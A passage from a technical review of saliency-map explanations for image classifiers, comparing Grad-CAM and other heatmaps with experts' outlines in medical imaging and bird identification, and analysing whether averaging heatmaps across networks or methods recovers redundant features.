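Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average IoU was still 26.6% below that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU, and it was wider for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The preprint also lists findings that occur in several places, which would be the closest match to the birder's complaint. The abstract of the journal version (2022) mentions only size and shape.

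Much of this gap could come from coarse resolution. In a Grad-CAM heatmap of 14 by 14 cells, each cell covers about 0.5% of the image. If a nodule is a quarter of that size and the heatmap highlights only the cell containing it, the IoU is 0.25 even though the location is right. Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are often long and thin. The classifier detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's IoU was 0.163 and its brightest point missed the device in almost two thirds of the images. A coarse grid could explain some of those misses, but it is a less convincing explanation when the point falls well away from the device. The hit rate does not show how often that happened, because it does not record distance.

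Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether the classifier or the heatmap method is at fault. An earlier study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), tested eight heatmap methods more directly on X-rays with pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) or pneumonia. One test replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, which erases what the network learned and should completely change a faithful heatmap. Five of the eight methods failed this test on the pneumothorax images and two failed it on the pneumonia images. A heatmap that barely changes in this test is poor evidence of which features the network missed.

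All eight methods also located abnormalities less well than networks trained to locate them. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a localisation network learns from outlines to find the whole abnormality, whereas a classifier needs to detect only enough of it to give the right label.

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, largely remove the heatmap method from the list of suspects. Their classifier cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches and scores each one separately. The score for a finding is the average of the patch scores,

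Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄)/64,

and a function called the sigmoid turns Z into a probability. The heatmap simply displays the patch scores. Regions that can replace one another also can't hide one another here, because a patch's score depends only on what is inside it. If such a network recognised a duck by its cheek and by its wing, both patches would be bright. A dark patch really does contribute little to the answer.

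On the ten findings that Saporta and colleagues had used, this classifier was as accurate as an ordinary one, with an average AUC of 0.907 against 0.908. These are some of the hit rates, with Grad-CAM applied to the ordinary classifier:

| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet, raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
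| Support devices | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Lung lesion | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Consolidation | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Because the patch scores account exactly for the network's sum, an unfaithful heatmap method cannot be the main reason the brightest point falls outside the radiologists' outline about half the time. Either the network draws its strongest evidence from places the radiologists did not outline, or the patches, each an eighth of the image's width, are too coarse to put the brightest point on a small target. These hit rates also appear to include X-rays on which the classifier missed the finding, whereas Saporta and colleagues excluded such X-rays.

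IoU gives a different ranking. On correctly detected findings, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, leads with 0.238, ahead of MedicalPatchNet's 0.164 to 0.168. MedicalPatchNet scores higher only when Wienholt and colleagues include findings that a method missed or wrongly reported, with 0.069 against 0.054. Such cases have no overlap and count as 0, so the lead probably reflects fewer detection errors rather than a better match with the outlines. MedicalPatchNet's higher hit rate and lower IoU suggest that its maps are better at locating a finding but worse at covering its full extent.

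### Eyes

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina in several visible ways at once, which makes it a better test of whether heatmaps miss features. In *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) combined three networks with ten heatmap methods. They used 81 photographs on which retinal specialists had marked four kinds of damage, including bleeding and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels). They divided each photograph into a 10 by 10 grid and selected the 15 cells where the specialists had marked the most damage and the 15 with the highest heatmap values. They then calculated what share of the first set was also in the second.

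Microaneurysms made up only 1% of the marked pixels, although they are crucial for early diagnosis. The researchers therefore weighted each microaneurysm pixel about 47 times as heavily as a bleeding pixel. Otherwise, a heatmap could have missed every microaneurysm and lost very little of its score, like a heatmap that misses a small cheek beside a large wing.

Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.51, compared with about 0.15 for a random selection of cells. The best combination, Grad-CAM with a VGG16 network, found between seven and eight of the experts' 15 cells on average. When the heatmap and the experts each select 15 cells, for every expert cell the heatmap misses, it includes one the experts didn't select. Recall and precision are therefore equal, and the score can't distinguish omissions from false alarms.

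In one of the two images with the lowest scores, the heatmap gave no importance to a large area of bleeding, which is a clear case of a missing feature. The other image showed only a few small lesions, and the researchers attribute its low score to cells that the heatmap highlighted and the experts did not. But when experts mark fewer than 15 cells, the score is divided by the number they marked, so extra cells lower the score only by taking the place of damaged ones. The heatmap must therefore have missed some of the lesions too.

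The networks had learned to grade the severity of the disease, and a network may be able to grade it without using every lesion. The dark bleeding could therefore be like the wing for network C or the wing for network A. Masking the highlighted lesions would help to decide which.

Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, studied glaucoma, in which the rim of the optic disc wastes away. They trained 20 networks of four designs and applied nine heatmap methods. They dropped two methods because their maps changed too little when the networks were retrained with many wrong labels. They used six standard sectors of the disc, plus the background around it, instead of outlines. For each heatmap, they kept the pixels above 75% of the maximum value and recorded which sector contained the most of these pixels.

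Modest glaucoma thins the rim mainly in the lower and upper sectors on the side nearest the temple. In heatmaps for glaucoma images from the researchers' own test set, the lower of these sectors ranked first in 17% of cases and the upper in 10%. The temporal sector between them ranked first most often, at 23%, and the background and the nasal sector each did so in about 16%. This partly matches medical practice, but some of the emphasis is in unexpected places.

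A measure that records only the highest-scoring sector of each heatmap does not give good evidence of missing features. A heatmap that highlighted both the upper and lower rim would be recorded under just one of them. The measure also does not adjust for sector size, so a large sector can score highest by chance.

The match with medical criteria disappeared on photographs from three other collections. The networks still classified the photographs in two of these collections reasonably well, with best balanced accuracies of about 89% and 85%. On the third, G1020, the background ranked first in 28% of the glaucoma cases. But the best of the 20 networks had a balanced accuracy of 52.5% on G1020, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so these heatmaps can't show which evidence a competent network leaves out.

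Sigut and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with one another. The average correlation between trained networks of different designs was about 0.125, lower than the roughly 0.25 sometimes reached between a trained network and one with random weights. The researchers do not attribute all of this disagreement to the heatmaps, because equally accurate networks may rely on different redundant areas of the image.

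### Scans in three dimensions and tissue slides

In a three-dimensional scan, a heatmap can highlight the wrong slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) compared heatmaps from a three-dimensional ResNet with Grad-CAM and from their own Medical Slice Transformer, whose maps show how strongly it weights each slice and each patch within a slice. A radiologist who did not know which network each map came from judged 150 maps per network, with 50 each from breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI.

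| Images | ResNet: right slice | ResNet: core of lesion | Transformer: right slice | Transformer: core of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Total | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The ResNet's heatmaps are mostly misplaced or too diffuse, and they often spread over slices with no lesion. On breast scans, the network had an AUC of 0.91, so it must have picked up evidence that its heatmaps did not locate. On knee scans, its AUC was only 0.69, so a weak classifier is more likely to be part of the problem. The transformer found the right slice in 47 of 50 knee scans but the core of the damage in only three, which suggests that it locates damage imprecisely within the slice.

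These ratings come from a single radiologist answering two yes-or-no questions, as the researchers acknowledge. The questions concern one lesion at a time. A map that points to one of three informative signs would pass, so the study provides almost no evidence about what the maps omit.

*“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* describes a lung scan with several abnormalities. The heatmap highlighted ground-glass opacities (hazy patches) and nodules, but not consolidation (airspace filled with fluid or other material) or fluid around the lung. The study used Simonyan and colleagues' gradient method, which gives two regions a score of 0 when either one alone is enough for the label. The areas that the heatmap did not highlight might therefore contain evidence that the network could use if the hazy patches were missing, or they might not help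 distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia.

Heatmaps can match an expert well when each feature is scored separately. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues trained networks to recognise skin, breast and lung tumours in stained tissue (*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, 2020). A pathologist labelled about 8,500 cells on separate test images. The researchers gave each cell the average heatmap value around its centre and measured how well these values separated cancer cells from the rest across all thresholds. For all three tumours, the score was clearly above the 0.5 expected from a random heatmap.

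This design counts a small missed cell as heavily as a large one and shows how many false alarms a user must accept to find a given share of the cancer cells. The heatmaps probably did better because the pathologist left out cells that were hard to identify, and because the networks classified small pieces of tissue, 200 pixels across, from which the researchers assembled the large heatmaps. A cancer cell in one piece therefore couldn't make a cell in another piece redundant.

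### How far experts agree with one another

Saporta and colleagues' two groups of radiologists disagreed about where some findings were. In the hit rates that Wienholt and colleagues reproduce, the point that a radiologist from one group marked as most representative of a pneumothorax always fell inside the other group's outline. The rate was 97% for an enlarged heart, 56% for lung opacity (a broad term for any abnormal shadow), and 51% for consolidation. The radiologists already knew from the label that the finding was present, so they disagreed only about its location.

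Heatmaps outscored radiologists on only a few conditions. One was consolidation, where Grad-CAM's average IoU was 56.1% higher than that of the second group of radiologists. The heatmap may have been good, but the two groups of radiologists also overlapped little with each other, which made their score easier to beat. When specialists disagree this much, a region missing from the heatmap may be one that other specialists would not have outlined either. Such disagreement doesn't explain regions missing from the heatmaps for pneumothorax or an enlarged heart.

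In glaucoma, specialists often cannot say which part of a photograph proves the disease, which is partly why Sigut and colleagues used sectors. The doctors who supplied some of their images had also relied on visual field tests and scans of the retinal layers for their diagnoses, so the label can be more certain than any mark an expert could place on the photograph.

Experts' outlines and heatmaps may also differ for good reasons. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of an enlarged heart. A radiologist naturally outlines the whole heart, whereas a heatmap tends to highlight the edges that are most informative for the network. Because the edges show how wide the heart is, a heatmap confined to them would miss nothing that matters to the diagnosis, but it would still get a low IoU.

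### Signals that experts had not named

Sometimes the expert's list of relevant features is incomplete. Van Craenendonck and colleagues recount how Poplin and colleagues predicted a person's age and sex from photographs of the retina. Eye specialists then examined 100 heatmaps and found that those from the networks trained to predict sex highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, the area of sharpest vision. Yamashita and colleagues followed up by studying features that people can measure, and found that the shape of the disc, the course of the arteries and the angle of one artery played a role in the prediction.

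Before this work, a specialist asked to outline the evidence for a person's sex in a retinal image could have marked little, so any heatmap would have scored badly even though the signal was real. The heatmaps gave only a rough location because they highlighted the disc, vessels and macula, which are the main landmarks of any retina. Researchers needed further measurements to turn the highlighted areas into features that an expert can name and check.

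The background in the glaucoma heatmaps may be a similar case. Sigut and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers covered more and more of the retina, starting from the optic disc. The results suggest that useful information remains outside the disc, possibly in the nerve fibre layer. The networks may instead have responded to texture unrelated to the disease, and a low overlap score is consistent with either explanation.

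A heatmap can also miss the regions experts mark because the network has learned a shortcut. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every X-ray with a fracture has the letter R in the corner and every other X-ray has an L. A network could classify every image correctly using only the letters. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the letter and never hit a fracture, while a useless one that highlighted random bones would sometimes hit one and score better. Something similar happened with their own networks. On an X-ray that the classifier wrongly labelled as pneumothorax, all the heatmap methods they compared highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition.

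A heatmap's overlap with an expert's outline doesn't show whether the network has found a new signal or a shortcut, because both lie outside the outline. Testing the network on images from other hospitals is more informative, as long as the coincidence behind the shortcut doesn't occur there too. An eye specialist could also measure the proposed feature directly, as Yamashita and colleagues did for the retina.

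### Labelled arrows and heatmaps

A heatmap could cover exactly the right regions and still be of little use to a reader who doesn't know what to look for in them. Pazzani and colleagues tested this with experts and beginners. In the study described at the beginning, 21 experienced birders each rated ten photographs with each of five kinds of annotation. They gave labelled arrows the highest ratings and heatmaps the lowest. Plain arrows, rectangles and verbal descriptions all received significantly higher ratings than heatmaps.

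Plain arrows also beat heatmaps, so the lack of names can't fully explain why heatmaps did worse. In a separate study, 26 birders preferred heatmaps averaged over several networks to heatmaps from a single network, so the content of a heatmap matters too. A fairer test of the format would use heatmaps that colour exactly the regions the arrows point to.

Preferences don't show whether an explanation helps people learn, so the researchers had 336 students with no birdwatching experience learn to tell apart three pairs of similar birds, including the two goldeneyes. The students saw one bird at a time and chose between two invented names, because a real name like "spotted towhee" would give the answer away. After each choice, they learned the right answer. Some also saw the photograph again with the important areas marked, while a control group got no annotation. The researchers counted a pair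 as mastered once a student had named nine out of ten consecutive birds correctly.

Students who saw heatmaps needed about as many attempts as those who saw no annotation, with no significant difference for any pair. Labelled arrows reduced attempts for all three pairs compared with both heatmaps and no annotation. The difference between arrows and heatmaps was clearest for the grebes (p < 0.001) and least clear for the goldeneyes (p < 0.05).

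The study can't separate the benefit of pointing to the right field marks from the benefit of naming them. Two other groups could have helped, since one was shown rectangles that pointed to the marks without naming them and the other was given only verbal descriptions. But the researchers stopped assigning students to these groups partway through to concentrate on arrows, heatmaps and the control group, and the results for the two smaller groups varied from one pair of birds to the next.

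## Averaging the heatmaps of several networks

If some training runs produce a network that recognises the common goldeneye by its cheek, and others one that recognises it by its wing, averaging their heatmaps could show a birder both marks. Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani argue in *User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification* that each run finds one sufficient way to classify the image, so combining runs may recover features that are important but redundant. The paper shows Grad-CAM heatmaps of the same bird from two networks, with the bright areas in entirely different places. Grad-CAM involves no random sampling, so the difference must come from the networks.

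Pazzani and colleagues also make a statistical argument that averaging heatmaps should reduce error, as averaging the predictions of several models does, especially if the models make different mistakes. The argument depends on every heatmap being a noisy copy of one correct heatmap, so that averaging cancels the noise. But if the networks use different features, there is no single correct heatmap, and the average is a blend of several. Whether a particular field mark shows in the average then depends on how many of the networks use it.

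### Three ways to make networks differ

Ahamed, Alipour and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Explanations of Image Classification with Ensembles of Learners*, proposed averaging for any network design and any heatmap method. Pazzani's paper, from the same group, describes three ways to obtain N different networks:

- **Random weights.** The networks start from identical bases, but the final part of each, which turns the base's output into a label, starts with different random weights. All the networks train on the same images.
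- **Leaving out a fold.** The researchers divide the training images into N parts, and each network trains on all but one of them.
- **Bagging.** Each network trains on a random sample of the images, drawn with replacement. Some images appear several times and others not at all. A sample as large as the original collection contains about 63% of its images on average.

Networks of the first kind may differ less than their name suggests, because they start from the same base. They all begin with the same encoded features and may differ mainly in how they weight them. The ten networks that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on CIFAR-100 had no shared base, so they could differ more.

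The averaging itself is simple. If H_k(i, j) is the score that network k's heatmap gives to the pixel at position (i, j), the combined heatmap is

H(i, j) = [H₁(i, j) + H₂(i, j) + … + H_N(i, j)] / N

### How well the average finds a known part

Pazzani and colleagues tested the method on HiRes Birds, their own collection of 14,380 photographs of 66 species, and on ISIC-2018, a public collection of 2,594 images of skin lesions. In one bird task, networks classified bills as large, medium or small, and the researchers measured the distance from each heatmap's centre of mass to a point that crowd workers had placed on the bill. In the other, networks distinguished six wing patterns. The researchers had no wing outlines for their own photographs, so they tested these heatmaps on 594 photographs from another collection. For the skin images, dermatologists had outlined five attributes, such as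 streaks and small cysts. The researchers trained the networks only on whether each attribute was present and used the outlines only to evaluate the heatmaps.

Averaging improved the results in both bird tasks with every heatmap method the researchers tried. On the skin images, it raised the IoU noticeably for Grad-CAM and LIME and only slightly for integrated gradients and gradient maps, although all four gains were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that Grad-CAM and LIME gained more because they highlight whole regions, which are easier to match to an outline than scattered pixels.

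The improvement in distance is weaker evidence than it looks, because it follows almost entirely from geometry. If all the heatmaps have the same total brightness, the centre of mass of the averaged heatmap is the average of their centres R_k. For any target point p, the triangle inequality gives

‖(R₁ + … + R_N)/N − p‖ ≤ (‖R₁ − p‖ + … + ‖R_N − p‖)/N

The centre of the averaged heatmap can't be further from the bill than the individual centres are on average, so only the size of the improvement is informative. If one network's centre is ten pixels to the left of the bill and another's is ten pixels to the right, their average is exactly on the bill, even if neither network uses the bill.

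The inequality doesn't strictly apply to the tests of bagging and leaving out a fold, because the researchers compared an average of ten networks with a single network trained on all the images. The average still came closer to the bill. The same geometry would produce a gain if the single network were about as far off as a typical member of the ensemble.

With the skin images, the researchers could also measure intersection and union separately. A larger intersection means better recall, and a smaller union means fewer false alarms. For LIME, integrated gradients and gradient maps, averaging increased the intersection and reduced the union. For Grad-CAM, averaging increased both, but it increased the intersection more. The averaged Grad-CAM maps therefore covered more of each attribute, but also more of the surrounding skin.

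None of these tests shows whether averaging recovers a feature that a single heatmap omits. A network that classifies wing patterns has to use the wing, so the test measures only how precisely the heatmap locates it. The dermatologists outlined several attributes, but the researchers computed and scored a separate heatmap for each. Testing the birder's complaint would require networks that classify species and separate recall scores for the cheek and the wing.

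Combining the skin networks also improved classification, raising the mean AUC from 0.82 to 0.86 (p = 0.03). The IoU of the averaged heatmap tended to rise as the researchers added networks and then levelled off. In their bird experiments, Soltani and colleagues saw similar results with 7 to 15 networks.

### What 26 birders preferred

Twenty-six birders with a median of 15 years' experience judged heatmaps for species identification, where several field marks matter. They saw 24 photographs of ten species, which formed five pairs of similar birds, including the two goldeneyes. Each photograph appeared once with a LIME heatmap from a single VGG16 network and once with the average of LIME heatmaps from eleven. The participants named the species and rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

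A separate group of 19 birders compared ordinary LIME heatmaps with contrast maps. A contrast map subtracts the heatmap for the most similar species from the heatmap for the correct one, so it emphasises the evidence that tells them apart. These are the median ratings from both studies:

| Statement | One network | Average of eleven | One network, second group | Contrast map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
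| The highlighting emphasises the important areas | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| I would recommend it for identifying this bird | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The birders preferred the averaged heatmaps on both statements (p < 0.001). They named 90.1% of the species correctly with ordinary heatmaps and 91.3% with averaged ones, which is not a significant difference. This result is weak evidence about whether averaging helps people identify birds, because the participants were experts and saw the original photograph next to the heatmap. Most of them could probably have named the bird without highlighting.

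It is also unclear why the birders rated the averaged heatmaps higher. Soltani and colleagues suggest two reasons. Averaging dims irrelevant areas that only a few runs highlight, and it picks up features that perhaps half of the runs miss. In one of their examples, a western grebe, the averaged heatmap includes the yellow bill and the black on the head that extends below the eye, and it no longer emphasises an irrelevant patch on the back. A birder might have rated it higher for either reason. The contrast maps, which use no additional networks, also got better ratings than ordinary heatmaps, so birders may care about removing clutter as well as finding missing marks.

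Because LIME samples at random, averaging eleven independent runs reduces the standard deviation of its sampling noise by a factor of √11, or about 3.3, even if all eleven networks are identical. The study had no control in which LIME ran eleven times on one network. If that control had received the same ratings, users could get the benefit without training ten more networks. Grad-CAM doesn't sample at random, though, so sampling noise can't explain its gains on skin images, and differences between networks probably account for at least some of the improvement.

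### A feature that few networks use

Averaging favours regions that many networks highlight. Suppose each of eleven networks highlights exactly one region of the duck with a score of 1. If nine highlight the cheek and two the wing, the mean scores are 9/11 and 2/11. Rescaling the brightest region to 1 puts the wing at 2/9, or 0.22, which is below the cut-off of 0.3 that Pazzani and colleagues use by default. The thresholded heatmap then shows only the cheek, just as nine of the individual heatmaps did. If eight networks highlight the cheek and three the wing, the wing scores 3/8, or 0.375, and remains in the thresholded heatmap.

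Adding more networks doesn't make the average show a feature that few of them use. Suppose each training run has a one in five chance of producing a wing network and otherwise produces a cheek network. An ensemble of eleven has at least three wing networks, enough to keep the wing above the cut-off, about 38% of the time. As the ensemble grows, the wing's relative brightness approaches 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which is below the cut-off. With 1,000 networks, the wing stays above it only about 1% of the time. For the wing to appear reliably in a large ensemble's average, more than 3 in 13 runs (23%) would have to produce wing networks. When the IoU levels off as an ensemble grows, the average has become stable, but it may still omit the wing.

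The threshold is much of the reason the wing disappears. On a continuous colour scale, the wing would still be visible, though faint. Its brightness also depends on the scale of each network's scores, because the mean is taken over unnormalised scores. If the two networks that use the wing gave scores twice as high as the others, the wing would reach 4/9, or 0.44, even though the same number of networks used it.

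*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) describes this kind of dilution in real networks. It compares the gradient maps of five individual networks with the map of their ensemble. The ensemble's map seems to contain information from all five, but some regions central to individual networks are less prominent in it.

### Union, intersection and clusters

In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Bykov, Höhne and colleagues warn that averaging heatmaps can hide how much they vary. They work with Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed value for each. Every draw from the distribution gives a slightly different network with its own heatmap. One way to turn a trained ordinary network into an approximate Bayesian one is to leave dropout on while it classifies images.

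One paper proposes a union map, which gathers the features that different sampled networks use, and an intersection map, which keeps the features they share. An earlier paper on the same idea, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), shows the spread across the networks' heatmaps as percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. A region is bright at a high percentile if even a small share of the networks highlight it strongly, and at a low percentile only if nearly all of them do.

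In the simplest version, the union is the maximum score for each region and the intersection is the minimum. Take the nine cheek networks and two wing networks again, and suppose that one of the cheek networks also highlights a patch of water:

| Combined heatmap | Cheek | Wing | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, rescaled | 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Union (maximum) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intersection (minimum) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

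The union map recovers the wing but makes the water just as bright, because taking the maximum keeps any region that even one network highlights, whether it is a field mark or a mistake. The intersection map is blank because the networks share no highlighted region, even though each one bases its answer on good evidence. A percentile is less extreme than a maximum, but at the 95th percentile, a region that only three of a hundred networks highlight would stay dark, so rare field marks would be lost along with rare mistakes.

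Bykov and colleagues suggest that both kinds of map could be useful in pathology. A doctor could use the regions that nearly all the sampled networks highlight to find the most certain signs of cancer quickly, or examine the uncertain regions, where human expertise may be most useful. For a birder looking for missing field marks, the union map is the better starting point, as long as someone then checks each highlighted region.

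Clustering retains more information than any of these maps. Bykov and colleagues group similar heatmaps of the same image and show each group's average and its share of the sampled networks. For a picture of trousers from Fashion-MNIST, they found seven groups. The duck's heatmaps would form two groups, one for the cheek with 82% of the networks and one for the wing with 18%. A reader could then tell this ensemble from one with the same mean heatmap in which all eleven networks use both regions but give the wing 2/9 of the cheek's score.

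Sampling from a Bayesian network takes less computation than training eleven networks, but the samples may vary less. Dropout, for example, produces variations of one trained network. If that network, like C, does not use the wing, its variations may not use it either, and then even the union map would not highlight it.

### Several methods for one network

Another approach combines the heatmaps that different methods produce for the same network. This can help when the network uses the wing but one method fails to show it. In the OR duck network from the second section, removing one region at a time gives each field mark a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2, so an average of the two methods would highlight both. Combining methods can't properly reveal the wing in network C, because that network doesn't use it. If the combined heatmap did highlight the wing, at least one of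 the methods would be misleading.

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, average five methods after rescaling each heatmap so that its scores add up to one. They justify this by assuming that every image has a true heatmap T. If E₁, …, E_J are the heatmaps from J methods and E is their mean, then

average of ‖E_j − T‖² = ‖E − T‖² + average of ‖E_j − E‖²

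The last term is the disagreement among the methods, which can't be negative. The mean heatmap's squared error is therefore no larger than the average squared error of the methods, whatever T is. As with the inequality for centres of mass, the mean can still be worse than the best method.

Rieger and Hansen also test a version that divides the mean at each point by the standard deviation σ across methods plus a constant ε. This dims areas where the methods disagree, which could include a wing that only some of them detect. But they set ε to ten times the average σ, so a point with average disagreement is only about 9% dimmer than a point with the same mean and no disagreement.

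They evaluated the heatmaps with a deletion test, scored so that a higher result means that the network's output fell sooner:

| Heatmap | Inception | ResNet101 | ResNet50 | VGG19 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 78.7 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 86.6 | 76.7 |
| Mean divided by σ + ε | 80.4 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 86.7 | 76.7 |

The combined heatmaps did at least as well as the best single method on every network, though the plain mean tied with it on ResNet50. A deletion test can detect when a heatmap misses a redundant region, so the gains fit the researchers' claim that combined heatmaps are more complete. In the examples they examined, the combined heatmaps also spread importance over more of the object, whereas one of the single methods concentrated on an isolated feature such as a bird's beak.

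Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, compared the mean, maximum and minimum of the heatmaps from twelve methods applied to a ResNet-18. With standardised scores, the brightest pixel fell on the object in 79% of cases for the mean, 67% for the maximum, 64% for the minimum and 72% for the individual methods on average. In a test that altered the highest-scoring pixels first, where lower is better, the mean and the maximum were nearly equal, at 0.023 and 0.022. The minimum scored 0.058, worse than the individual methods at 0.051. The maximum might have recovered more features than the mean, but the location of the brightest pixel can't show how many features a heatmap covers.

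They also tested a method that learns from people's outlines how to combine the heatmaps. Its best version had the highest hit rate, 81%, but scored 0.102 in the pixel test, twice as bad as the individual methods. Training on the outlines made the combined heatmap match people's judgments better but reflect the network less accurately. Such a heatmap could highlight the wing because birders outline wings, even if the classifier doesn't use them.

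More recent experiments show that a simple mean can also do worse than its best component. Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, a conference paper from April 2026, combined ten methods by averaging and by four voting rules. One rule, the Borda count, gives each patch points according to its rank in each heatmap and adds them up. The others use the rankings in different ways. The researchers then masked the 20 highest-ranked patches and measured how well a ResNet-18 could still classify the images. Lower scores are better:

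| Heatmap | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple mean | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Four voting rules, all heatmaps | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Four voting rules, selected heatmaps | 0.30–0.32 | 0.48–0.49 |

The voting rules consistently beat the best single method on this measure only after Xu and colleagues selected which heatmaps to include. The theory behind the rules assumes that every ranking is a noisy version of one true ranking, and that large errors are exponentially less likely than small ones. They kept a group of top heatmaps that fitted this assumption and credit the fit for the improvement, though leaving out poor heatmaps may also explain some of it. On a related ImageNet measure, based on changed predictions instead of accuracy, the best single method still did better, scoring 0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43 for the selected votes (lower is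 better).

When everything but the top patches was masked, the combined heatmaps did about as well as the best single method, with nearly every ImageNet score at 0.62. So the selected votes were better at finding evidence whose removal breaks the classification, but no better at finding evidence that is enough on its own. Redundancy would produce this pattern, as it did in the deletion and insertion tests of the OR duck.

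The duck ensemble does not fit the assumption of one true ranking well. Nine networks rank the cheek first and two rank the wing first because they work differently, not because of noise. A filter based on agreement could remove the two wing heatmaps as outliers, although only those two would address the birder's complaint.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained separate networks on non-overlapping parts of the data and combined their heatmaps. The results did not differ meaningfully from those of networks trained on the same data. This suggests that bagging or leaving out a fold may not offer much advantage over changing the random weights.

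### Which classifier the average explains

The main objection to averaging across networks is that the averaged heatmap doesn't describe any one of them. Suppose a birding app runs network C, which ignores the wing, but displays a heatmap averaged over eleven networks, where the wing is bright. Network C's confidence drops to 0.50 when the cheek is hidden, but a user who sees the bright wing would reasonably expect the app to recognise a duck that has turned its head away. The averaged heatmap agrees better with the birder than network C's own heatmap does, but it is less faithful to the classifier in the app.

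An averaged heatmap can still help someone who wants to know which parts of a photograph contain evidence for the species, regardless of which network might use it. Xu and colleagues call this data discovery and distinguish it from explaining a model. A birder writing a field guide could use the averaged heatmap, but a user deciding whether to trust the app's answer needs an explanation of the app's own network.

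An obvious reply to the objection is to use the whole ensemble in the app. The averaged heatmap then explains the classifier that gives the answer, and for some methods it exactly equals the heatmap of the networks' mean output. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so this holds for gradient maps. Bykov and colleagues prove the same for integrated gradients and for a basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output score back through its layers to the pixels. It also holds for Shapley values, because they are averages of differences in output.

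The average of the networks' heatmaps equals the ensemble's heatmap only if the ensemble averages the same quantity that the heatmaps explain, so averaged gradient maps of class scores don't exactly explain an ensemble that averages probabilities. The equality also fails for maps that show only the size of each derivative, because opposite signs no longer cancel. It fails for Grad-CAM because the method sets negative sums to zero in each network's heatmap before the averaging.

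Pazzani and colleagues note that the computation an ensemble needs grows in proportion to the number of networks, although the networks can train in parallel. Classifying an image also takes eleven runs instead of one, and a LIME explanation with 1,000 masked copies takes 11,000. But the ensemble may be more accurate, as it was on the skin images. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) gives a more extreme example of this trade-off. An average of 60 networks predicted people's ratings of how authentic images looked better than any single network did, but explaining one image by masking took several hours. Gradient maps would take much less computation because they need only one backward pass through each network.

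Even for a deployed ensemble, two bright field marks don't mean that either one is enough. Suppose each of the eleven networks uses only one region, gives a confidence of 0.97 when that region is visible alone and 0.50 when it is hidden, and the ensemble averages these confidences:

| Cheek networks and wing networks | Wing's brightness relative to the cheek's | Confidence, cheek only | Confidence, wing only |
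|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 2 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 8 and 3 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 6 and 5 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

With six cheek networks and five wing networks, both regions are bright in the averaged heatmap, but neither alone gives the ensemble the required confidence of about 0.88. Both are therefore necessary at that threshold, as they are for network B. The ensemble would still choose the right species from the wing alone, but with much less confidence than a user might expect from the heatmap.

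## Training one network to use more of the features

An ensemble may recognise a goldeneye by both its cheek and its wing only because some of its networks use the cheek and others use the wing. Researchers have also tried to make a single network use more features. They hide the features it already relies on, add expert-named features to its task, or steer its heatmaps during training. With any of these methods, the explanation may highlight the wing even though the species label still depends only on the cheek. Researchers therefore also need to test whether changing the wing affects the label.

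### Erasing the evidence already found

Much of this work comes from weakly supervised object localisation, in which a program has to find an object although its training images have labels but no outlines. The usual starting point is the class activation map, or CAM. Like Grad-CAM, it adds up the grids F_i of the last convolutional layer, but it takes the weight of each grid directly from the layer that computes the score for label c:

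CAM(c) = Σ_i W(c,i) F_i

For a dog, the map often covers only the face, because the face is enough for the label. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, proposed erasing the face and training again:

1. Train a network to classify the images.
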